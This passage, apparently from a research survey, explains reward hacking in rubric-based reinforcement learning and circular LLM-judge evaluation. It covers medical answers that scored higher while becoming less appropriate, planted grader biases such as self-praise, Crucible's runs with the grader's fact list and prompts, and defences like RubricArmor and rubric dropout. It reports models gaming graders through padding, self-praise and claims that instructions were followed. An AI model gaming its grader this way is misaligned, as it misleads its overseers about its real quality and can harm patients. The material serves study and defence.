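A follow-up paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), repeated each main training run three times and tested several possible causes. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured the coverage and appropriateness of their medical answers. *Coverage* was the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each question. *Appropriateness* was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The training did not use the physicians' criteria.

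In the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

Two models that compared the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent. But both almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, one of them only narrowly, and they disagreed in science. So training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse.

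The paper then looked for the cause of the decline in medicine by changing one thing at a time:

- Making the answers 42 per cent shorter left appropriateness about the same.
- Switching to a judge from another model family didn't change the order of the methods.
- Training on example answers from the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, gave a model that scored above the untrained one.
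- A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it also stopped the model from learning.
- Grouping the same criteria, word for word, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met all of them, recovered a third of the loss.
- Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent.

The paper concludes that the weakness lies in adding up scores on separate criteria, because an answer that fails the most important one can make up the points elsewhere. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care requires clinical reasoning, while reminding the patient to drink water requires almost none. If the two count equally, the model can raise its score more easily by learning to give the reminder.

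The researchers also found this incentive without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes are probably noise.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
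| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer could lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and still score about 6 points higher. A developer can run a check like this with few resources before training.

The paper presents its result as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who had blamed rubrics that leave too much out. But grouping recovered only a third of the loss. The paper's improved method also voids a group's credit under certain conditions, yet it still left the smaller model well below the untrained one on appropriateness. Both explanations are probably partly right. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so the loss of appropriateness is also a model's judgement.

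### CHERRL: planting a bias on purpose

When a real grader is gamed, it is hard to know which of its weaknesses the model found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known weakness. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores an answer against the rubric, from 0 to 1. The other checks only whether the answer has some irrelevant feature:

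reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four planted biases rewarded particular words or phrases, a polite or reassuring tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on health questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks about following instructions, which made eight settings in total. If the reward rises while the rubric score stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the planted bias.

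The model exploited the bias in six of the eight. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. They also calculated an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

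| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Closing phrases such as "feel free" | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words such as "empower" | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The model tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. The researchers suggest that training first reinforces such a feature as a side effect of rewarding good answers, and the bonus then becomes the main thing reinforcing it. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were six cases and one was out of order. It held when they changed the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus made exploitation start earlier.

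Coverage graders may be especially vulnerable to this. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria from the start, so length resembles the features the model exploited early. CHERRL did not test length or coverage directly.

Once the model had found a feature, the feature spread more slowly if it was harder to produce. When asked for the three-part format, Qwen3-4B produced it 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features, and the format also spread much more slowly in training.

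Exploiting the bias reduced the model's real ability. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The models that learned the closing phrases and the reassuring tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they kept a little of the benefit. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, which is lower than the untrained model.

The researchers also built a program in which a language model searches the training records for the start of exploitation. The model is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate scores. The program detected exploitation in all six runs, and the better version's estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged samples from fixed points in training one at a time, missed three of the six. The search works better because a polite closing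 looks harmless in one answer and suspicious only when most answers have one.

CHERRL's artificial bias can add half as much as a perfect rubric score, while real judges have many weaker biases. Its supposedly clean judge is also a language model. Two authors marked answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from that judge's by 0.095 on average. Most of the analysis rests on one small model.

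### When experts preferred the trained model

Human experts have judged some models to be better after training on rubrics. *CLR-voyance* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to support decisions about hospital patients, using rubrics that take account of what later happened to the patient. In blind comparisons with other models, clinicians preferred its answers overall to those of its base model, Qwen3-8B, and those of GPT-5. Its lead was clearest among the clinicians who judged spine cases.

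Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated medical consultations, with another model playing a patient who might hide a symptom or refuse advice. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6 per cent of cases, its information gathering in 90.7 per cent and its treatment plans in 75.3 per cent. In a separate test with difficult patients, the trained model missed 31 per cent fewer warning signs.

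Their reward differed from a list of facts in ways that may have helped. A judge with access to the correct diagnosis rated 26 aspects of each consultation from 1 to 5. Diagnosis and treatment together had five-ninths of the weight, and the other aspects included whether the notes were brief and whether the model repeated questions. The ratings gave up to 3 points, and the reward then subtracted up to 3 points for dangerous behaviour and technical failures, so a single serious failure could cancel the whole score. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had only positive weights, so no mistake could do this.

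*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A language model generated a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of several thousand published papers, and a frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans. Mahmoud and colleagues found this model family notably generous among their candidates, and Goel and colleagues also found such models too lenient. They therefore told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first, and to credit a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general rules, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

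The researchers added two more safeguards. Because early plans had grown much longer, they deducted a full point from any plan over 750 words, enough to cancel a perfect score. They also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade plans during development. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's did not rise as much, and later plans contained superfluous detail. The researchers used the version from step 100.

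Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours judging pairs of plans for 100 research goals, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of judgements, and their average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They chose it more often for meeting the requirements (77.1 per cent) and for soundness (72.5 per cent), but less often for clarity (43.7 per cent) and feasibility (36.4 per cent).

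The plans therefore improved overall but became more complicated, a milder version of the loss of conciseness in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers. The word limit restricted the plans' length but not their complexity. Goel and colleagues attribute the added complexity to the training grader, which rated the plans higher for efficient use of money and effort as training went on, while Claude rated them lower.

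## Knowing or guessing the fact list in advance

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn by trial and error what a grader rewards. Developers can skip the trial and error if they build a system with the same model, prompts or fact list that will later grade it. Researchers call this overlap *circularity*, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, the automatic grader in the TREC 2024 RAG track used GPT-4o, and so did GINGER, a question-answering system designed for that track.

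### Leaked lists, predictable lists and shared judges

A system can overlap with its grader in three ways:

- A *leaked list* is one that the system already has. Nobody has to steal it, because organisers often publish old lists for reuse, and a language model may read them during training.
- A *predictable list* stays secret, but a model can work out much of it from the question and the source.
- A *shared judge* is a matcher that developers use inside a system to check its drafts, and that someone then uses to grade the finished answers.

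A writer who obtains the grader's list of ten facts about the water shortage can write one short sentence for each and score 1.0 on recall, sentence precision and F1, as Answer C does, without thinking about what the town should do. A writer without the list can also avoid that thinking by asking a language model to read the article and pick out ten facts that a good answer should contain. If seven of them are on the grader's list, ten sentences stating the model's facts score 0.7 on all three measures, slightly below Answer A's F1 of 0.75. If the same model also wrote the grader's list, nine might match, and the score would be 0.9.

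A third writer runs each draft sentence through the grader's own matcher, which catches some real mistakes. But if the matcher wrongly accepts a vague remark about unusual weather in place of the rainfall figure, the writer keeps the remark and the grader gives it credit.

A judge may also prefer text by its own model family. This is hard to prove because, as *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) points out, that text may be better or clearer. The paper proposes planting a known contradiction of the source and checking whether the judge finds it, since this test has a right answer and leaves less room for taste. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports experiments on data from two earlier TREC contests in which language-model judges significantly favoured search rankings produced by language models.

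### How Crucible works

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues measured how much a system could gain from each kind of overlap. Their system, Crucible, targets Auto-ARGUE, which checks each sentence of a report against a fact list and against the documents it cites. They knew the grader unusually well because they had worked closely with its developers and with the organisers of the contest that supplied the questions.

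The 19 report requests came from a 2024 pilot in NeuCLIR, a TREC track on searching in several languages. Systems had to write reports with citations from ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, which came with English machine translations. For each request, assessors read relevant documents in the original language and wrote about 10 to 20 questions with acceptable answers, without using a language model.

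Crucible begins by writing a fact list of its own:

1. It searches for relevant documents and has the language model Llama 3.3 summarize each one and write questions and answers in the style of Auto-ARGUE's lists.
2. It merges questions that mean the same thing and keeps the 20 that seem most important.
3. It looks in the documents for passages that answer each question and condenses each passage into one sentence.
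4. It keeps the sentences in which the model has most confidence, up to 1, 5 or 20 per question depending on the length of the report.
5. It joins the sentences into a report, with each one citing the document it came from.

One request concerned lawsuits against Bayer over the weedkiller Roundup. Crucible generated a question about how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost, and its sentence on this also mentioned the claim that Roundup contained a carcinogen. That answered a question on the assessors' list about what the lawsuits alleged. Another of Crucible's questions, how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, matched one on the assessors' list. So a system's list can raise its score without matching the grader's list exactly.

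Auto-ARGUE also ran on Llama 3.3, so even the version of Crucible that received no secrets shared a model with its grader. A companion paper by Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports that this version covered 58 per cent of the listed facts, compared with 51 per cent for BulletPoints, one of the best systems in the 2024 pilot, and 23 per cent for GINGER. GINGER was designed for a different task and grader, so some of Crucible's lead may come from being designed with knowledge of what Auto-ARGUE counts.

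### Giving Crucible the prompts and the list

To simulate a shared judge, Dietz and colleagues had Crucible check its candidate sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts. One filter removed sentences that failed a prompt checking whether the cited document supported them. Others removed sentences or passages that did not contain the intended fact. These filters still used Crucible's own list of facts.

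To simulate a leaked or perfectly predicted list, they replaced Crucible's list with the assessors' list. The table gives the change from the basic version, as Auto-ARGUE scored it:

| What Crucible received | Change in Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|
| Prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18 to 20% |
| Prompts for checking facts | Nugget density rose by 11 to 140%, relevant sentences by 3 to 7% |
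| The assessors' fact list | Recall rose by 44 to 59% |
| The list and the prompts | All four measures reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

The prompts alone usually lowered recall, because a filter can only remove sentences. They helped more on the other measures, although Dietz and colleagues describe this evidence as a weak signal. A programming error also left out part of Crucible's instructions in these runs. The companion paper corrected this error, and in its runs the two kinds of filter together raised citation support from 0.60 to 0.93 and lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.56.

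The near-perfect scores in the last row are from a simulation in which Dietz and colleagues supplied the whole list to find out how high the scores could go. They judged the gains to be artefacts of inside knowledge. Nobody had leaked the list, and no system had guessed all of it.

The researchers read two reports on the Roundup request themselves, rather than having independent assessors grade the reports. One was by the basic version and the other by the version with the list and prompts, and the researchers disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The basic report gave a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements. The other named the parties more clearly, and one researcher found its citations more trustworthy. Two reports on one topic are too few to be conclusive, but the difference between them was clearly less obvious to readers than the scores suggest.

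When the team inspected the reports, they concluded that the unfiltered citations had mostly been correct and that the citation filter favoured sentences whose support was easier to see in the source. This may have been useful to readers who want to check claims, but it also means that much of the rise in citation support did not come from removing errors.

### How much of a list a system can guess

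The simulation sets an upper limit, and real systems should fall below it. In Bartles and colleagues' study of health questions, no model given only the question scored above an F1 of about 35 per cent against human lists. Crucible's 58 per cent recall is higher partly because it reads the documents first, and partly because a sentence can cover a listed fact that Crucible hadn't identified. The two figures measure different things, so they are only a rough guide.

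Models guess better after seeing examples of the list-writers' work. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for questions from HealthBench and another collection. Without examples, its rubrics shared few words with the human ones, and a language model judged their content only moderately similar. Its rubrics came closer to the human ones when it was given human rubrics for similar questions, and also when it was trained on human rubrics. Shared wording is a poor measure of shared content, but a developer with a few hundred old rubrics could learn something about the next one.

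For TREC 2025, the Crucible team themselves tried to predict the assessors' questions by training a classifier on data from the NeuCLIR pilot to recognize questions like those assessors had written (Dietz, Li and colleagues, *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*). In the RAGTIME track, Auto-ARGUE gave a coverage of 0.33 when Crucible chose its questions with the classifier and 0.27 when it chose the most frequent ones. The median for all systems was also 0.33, so the classifier raised Crucible's coverage only to the median.

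Lists that models write are probably easier to guess. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, uses a language model to screen a large pool of candidate criteria for 104 questions, keeping those that get consistent verdicts and separate the systems. No experts write the criteria, though the developers checked a sample of the model's verdicts against human ones. Models easily agree on the criteria that remain, which suggests that a competing model might well generate them too, but the paper does not test this.

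### Crucible in TREC 2025

Crucible's developers entered it in several TREC 2025 tracks. Three of them also helped organise the RAGTIME track, but they did not use the new fact lists to develop Crucible. They knew that Auto-ARGUE would check the citations in RAGTIME, and most of their runs used Auto-ARGUE's own prompt as a filter. They write that these runs would get very high scores "by design".

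Lawrie and colleagues later published both Auto-ARGUE's scores and human assessments for the short reports. The table gives sentence support, the share of sentences that their citations fully support:

| Crucible run | Auto-ARGUE | Human assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| A similar run with the citation filter | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The filtered run that people rated highest | 0.93 | 0.64 |

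The filter raised Auto-ARGUE's score by 12 points and the human score by 5. People still found only about half of the sentences fully supported, while Auto-ARGUE rated nearly all of them as supported. GPT-5 Mini made 7,961 of the 25,032 judgements counted as human, because an error in distributing the work had left them undone. It graded strictly, so it may have lowered the human scores.

Dietz and colleagues saw another sign of circularity when they compared tracks. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE gave their filtered runs almost identical support scores, whichever way Crucible had extracted its sentences. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the scores of three filtered runs differed more, at 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues concluded that their attack had exposed a weakness in the grader's prompt.

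In the later human assessments for RAGTIME, people also gave nearly equal scores, between 0.54 and 0.56, to the four filtered runs that Dietz and colleagues had compared. Auto-ARGUE's similar scores for these runs may therefore reflect the reports or the task rather than a failure to detect differences. Its inflated scores are stronger evidence of a problem, although the same table shows that it also scored other teams' reports higher than people did.

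In DRAGUN, where human assessors marked the reports, Crucible's runs scored 0.157 to 0.173 for supporting the assessors' answers, against a median of 0.108. Drafting a fact list first therefore seems to have helped it cover what people wanted, but its reports also contradicted those answers more often than the median system's did. Adding the filter for facts raised the support score only from 0.166 to 0.173, which could easily be chance.

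### The UMBRELA probe

An earlier experiment dealt with search results instead of reports. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source program that has a language model grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Like a coverage grader, this relevance grader can use the same judge as the system it grades.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared UMBRELA's grades with those of human assessors on the search task in the TREC 2024 RAG track. Rankings of 75 systems based on the two sets of grades had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the study concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that 15 weak systems were easy to tell from the rest, which made the agreement look better. Among the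 best 60, tau was 0.84.

They then tested what would happen if every team had built UMBRELA into its system:

1. They took each system's ranked list of passages.
2. They moved the passages that UMBRELA had graded highest to the top, and kept the original order among passages with equal grades.
3. They scored the new lists with UMBRELA's grades and again with human grades. The measure, NDCG, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top and has a maximum of 1.

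By human assessment, the reordered lists were better than the originals. A developer would be right to use UMBRELA this way. But UMBRELA's scores then agreed much less with human ones:

| Systems compared | Tau, original lists | Tau, reordered lists |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

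Among the best 60 systems, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders rose from 8 to 18 per cent. Twelve systems now had nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's grades. This happens because every list is now ordered by UMBRELA's own grades, so a system's score can still depend on which passages it found but no longer on how well it ordered them.

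Comparing the 0.38 for the best ten systems with 0.89 exaggerates the drop, because UMBRELA already agreed poorly with people about the best systems. For the best 20, reordering lowered tau only from 0.51 to 0.44. The negative figure for the best five comes from only ten pairs of systems. People had judged only 27 queries, too few to separate systems that are nearly tied. The drop among the best 60 is the most reliable result.

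Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered a real system, uwc1, built to mislead the automatic grades. It pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs. It ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team's second entry used a language model to reorder the organisers' baseline, which raised it from 9th to 4th by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by automatic ones. The same kind of technique can therefore produce a real improvement or a mostly illusory one.

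### Why a useful judge becomes a worse measure

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a spiral that might follow. Researchers test a judge on existing systems, find that its ratings match people's, and recommend it. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The judge now grades systems that already meet its criteria, so its scores partly measure access to the judge, and companies may choose worse systems based on those scores.

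Dietz uses BM25, a classic keyword search method, to illustrate the problem. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine.

The UMBRELA probe supports the middle of this argument, since reordering both helped people and damaged the measurement. The last step is a prediction, as none of these experiments followed a company that adopted a worse system because of a circular score.

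Dietz also doubts the usual safeguards, such as ensembles of judges and varied prompts, because developers can build the same techniques into their systems. Dietz argues that they cannot embed human judgement in the same way, and so recommends fresh human judgements of current systems in every evaluation cycle. This argument is only partly convincing, because developers can train a model to imitate human choices, as in Gao and colleagues' work on reward models, although the imitation will have its own errors. They still can't get a person's reaction to an answer before anyone has read it.

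### Secret lists, blind tests and reserved judges

In a *blinded evaluation*, developers don't know the fact list, the grading model or its prompts until the grading is over. This prevents direct leaks, but until the details are published, outsiders lose one advantage of a coverage grader, being able to check the score and see which facts an answer missed. Publishing everything afterwards fixes this for that evaluation, but the list may then enter the training data of later models.

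One compromise is for developers to submit software instead of answers. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a TREC project that does this for automatic judges on a platform called TIRA. Participants package their programs so that the organisers can rerun them on new questions and reports. The organisers hide the names of the teams whose reports the judges grade, keep the human assessments secret and return scores through an online service. The project's proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge*, presents this as a way to combine blind testing with long-term reproducibility. But other researchers still depend on the organisers to run the service, and a team that submits many variants can learn something from each score.

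Organisers can also reserve a model for grading or take a majority vote among several models unrelated to the system under test, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They concede that different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so a reserved model may still share the habits of the system it grades. Companies also retire or update models without notice, and then nobody can repeat the grading exactly. Open models avoid that problem, but developers can use them too.

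Farzi and colleagues found a possible sign of such kinship when they used two models to predict Auto-ARGUE's ranking of the RAGTIME systems. Llama 3.1, from the same family as Auto-ARGUE's model, predicted the coverage ranking slightly better than Qwen2.5 (tau of 0.69 against 0.67). Qwen2.5 came slightly closer to the official rankings in the other two tracks. The differences are small, so this is weak evidence at most.

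Human-written lists cost more. Farzi and colleagues estimate that a large TREC campaign easily costs tens of thousands of dollars. Having people correct a model's draft is cheaper, but Dietz, Zendel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to accept it even when it was wrong. They propose planting deliberate errors to check that assessors are paying attention. To test whether a list is secret, they suggest having a language model predict it, grading every system with the predicted list, and checking whether the ranking changes. If the ranking barely changes, the real list was easy to guess.

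Making a list harder to guess can also make it less useful to readers. Dietz admits that people find it increasingly difficult to write facts that a model can't anticipate. The assessors of the town's question could replace the reservoir level with the name of the engineer who inspected the pipes. That would be hard for most systems to guess, but few readers would want to know it. The reservoir level is predictable because it matters, and a system that predicts it has understood something about the question.

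## Changing the grader so that gaming pays less

A blinded evaluation keeps developers from using the fact list, but pasted sentences and padding can still score well. Length caps and copy checks stop some of this. Researchers have also tried to fix the scoring itself, mostly by changing the criteria or how they are combined.

### Penalties for faults

One fix is to add absence criteria, such as "Contains no errors." *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes a precision objective to reduce reward hacking, classifies criteria as absence or presence by their wording alone. "Correctly states that the reservoir was low" is a presence criterion because it checks only one required fact. A rubric can therefore use "correctly" in every line and still leave most false statements unpenalized.

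The small rubric for the town's question has one absence criterion, which covers only false causes of the shortage. Suppose the rubric's author widens that criterion to cover any claim the article doesn't support and keeps its weight at 4 points. Answer D contains three false statements, so it loses 4 of its 14 points. Answer C loses nothing, because every sentence in it comes from the article. The author then adds a 6-point criterion that the answer "recommends a measure and supports it with evidence from the article". Answer C fails this criterion because it recommends nothing.

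| Rubric | Answer A | Answer D (padded) | Answer C (pasted), strict matcher | Answer C, loose matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| With a penalty for any unsupported claim | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| With the recommendation criterion as well | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Answer D loses the same 4 points under the wider criterion whether it contains one false statement or three. A grader could instead check every sentence, as ARGUE does with citations, and 12 of Answer D's 15 sentences would pass. That requires 15 verdicts instead of one. It also requires a reliable source to check against, but on many medical questions the matcher has only its own knowledge.

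Faults are hard to list because a rubric's author can work out from the question what an answer needs, but not how it might go wrong. Nobody writing a rubric about a water shortage would think to forbid the claim that the mayor resigned. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid earns the same 9 points as one that keeps to the question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the language models that wrote the rubrics could include "pitfall" items, but only for mistakes they had predicted.

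A rubric can even reward unsupported claims. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. One question asked for a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contained no prevention trials. A rubric by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as proof of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an answer explaining that the evidence gave no figure scored 36.

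Qin and colleagues then told three models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence. On 45 difficult questions, the share of rubrics that a dishonest answer could exploit fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5, from 42 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was clearly larger than chance might produce. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited, partly because the researchers also used the lists to decide which answers counted as dishonest. One of the researchers inspected and revised all 169 lists by hand.

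### Criteria against known tricks

A developer who has seen a model use a trick can forbid it on every question. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a method for training models to follow detailed instructions. Early in training, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the matcher gave it credit. The researchers therefore added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd additions such as long self-evaluation and that it end in a complete sentence.

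They report that this solved the problem, but they base this on reading sample answers and give no count of how often the trick appeared. In the printed example, a teacher asks for five number jokes, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the two criteria, the model explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then rewrote the whole set several times until the text broke off. With them, it wrote five jokes and stopped, but the answer still wasn't fully correct because all five involved fruit or vegetables.

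The researchers also trained the matcher on human verdicts, which raised its F1 against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. This helps against loose matching but takes thousands of human judgements. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, even a much stronger matcher made the same kinds of mistake, though less often.

Finally, *AdvancedIF* gave a reward only when an answer met every criterion. Models trained this way fully satisfied 58.1 per cent of the test rubrics on average, against 53.6 per cent for models that earned partial credit. The test counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favours the stricter reward. All-or-nothing scoring stops a writer from making up for a missing essential point with several easy ones, but it doesn't penalise faults outside the rubric. With the town's original rubric, Answer D would score 1 and Answer A, which omits the closed well, would score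 0.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Instead of waiting for a model to find a weakness, developers can search for it in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present a system called RubricArmor that does this with several copies of a language model and a separate matcher:

1. One copy writes a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task in some serious way. It also describes the failure.
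3. The matcher checks that the answer really earns full marks.
4. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
5. A repairer revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric checks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the error. On the town's question, the attacker might submit Answer D, and the repair might be the wider penalty for false claims. An attack counts only if it earns full marks, so Answer C would lead to a repair only if the matcher were loose.

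Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. A rubric was right if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a tie counted as half. The table gives the average accuracy:

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Method from *Chasing the Tail*, the strongest rival | 74.0% |
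| RubricArmor, with the attacker only describing possible failures | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, with answers that were not deliberately bad | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor, complete | 77.1% |

The gain depended on writing actual bad answers; asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little. The rubrics grew very little, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one test, so the improvement came from better criteria.

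Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but GPT-4.1 judged all of them. One benchmark, AlpacaEval, compares each answer with a reference model's answer. Its length-controlled version estimates how often the trained model would win if the answers were equally long. For Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the ordinary win rate from 27.7 to 39.6 per cent but the length-controlled rate only from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent, so more than half of the gain seems to come from longer answers.

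The method needs many model calls per question, but only once, before training. Yang and colleagues also warn that a mistake by the quality judge can end up in the rubric. Because the same model served as attacker, judge and repairer, a false claim that it classifies as true would probably go uncaught in all three roles.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover faults that first appear during training. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria at every training step. For each question, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from a comparison model, either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per question. Some penalize padding directly, such as one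 for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and compared the results on AlpacaEval:

| Reward during training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall score from a model | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
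| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics alone raised the win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-controlled rate. The new criteria raised both, although a fixed set of general criteria did almost as well on the length-controlled rate.

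These win rates come from model judges. Rezaei and colleagues also used tests with an answer key, where a model judge's preferences can't affect the result. On GPQA Diamond, a model trained on expert rubrics scored 36.2 per cent, and adding new criteria raised this to at most 38.1 per cent. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four answers.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a starting rubric for each question. During training, the same language model reads the latest answers from the model being trained, then writes positive criteria that reward useful information in those answers and negative criteria that penalize unwanted behavior. One example of such behavior is copying retrieved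 text word for word to make the citations look precise, which is the strategy behind Answer C.

To keep the rubric short, the system deletes any new criterion on which all the answers get the same verdict, and keeps the ones on which answers differ most. The drawback is that if every answer contains the same fault, it deletes the criterion against that fault. That criterion would not have affected training anyway, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question.

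Changing the rubric in this way raised the average score by up to 2 points over the starting rubric alone. Training with a single general rubric for all questions hardly improved the model's score (54.7 before, 54.8 after), while training with the search-based starting rubrics raised it to 56.7. These tests mostly use a model to match answers against rubrics, so they are coverage graders themselves, and part of the gain could be better gaming. Shao and colleagues did not report how much copying the negative criteria prevented.

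A changing rubric also makes progress harder to track, since scores of 0.8 at step 100 and step 500 may reflect different criteria. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress with a fixed set of human-written rubrics. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, point out that neither changing rubrics nor penalizing faults lets a developer detect when gaming has begun.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

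*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but varies which ones count toward the score. At each training step, it removes a random share of a question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the score from the rest. All answers to the same question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Tests use the full rubric. The matcher checks every criterion anyway, so the method adds no model calls.

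The idea is that a trick for one criterion stops paying reliably. On average, an answer's lead over the others shrinks in proportion to the share removed, and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. What changes is the noise. If f is the share removed, the variance that dropout adds to an answer's score is approximately:

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × difference from the group's average on that criterion)²

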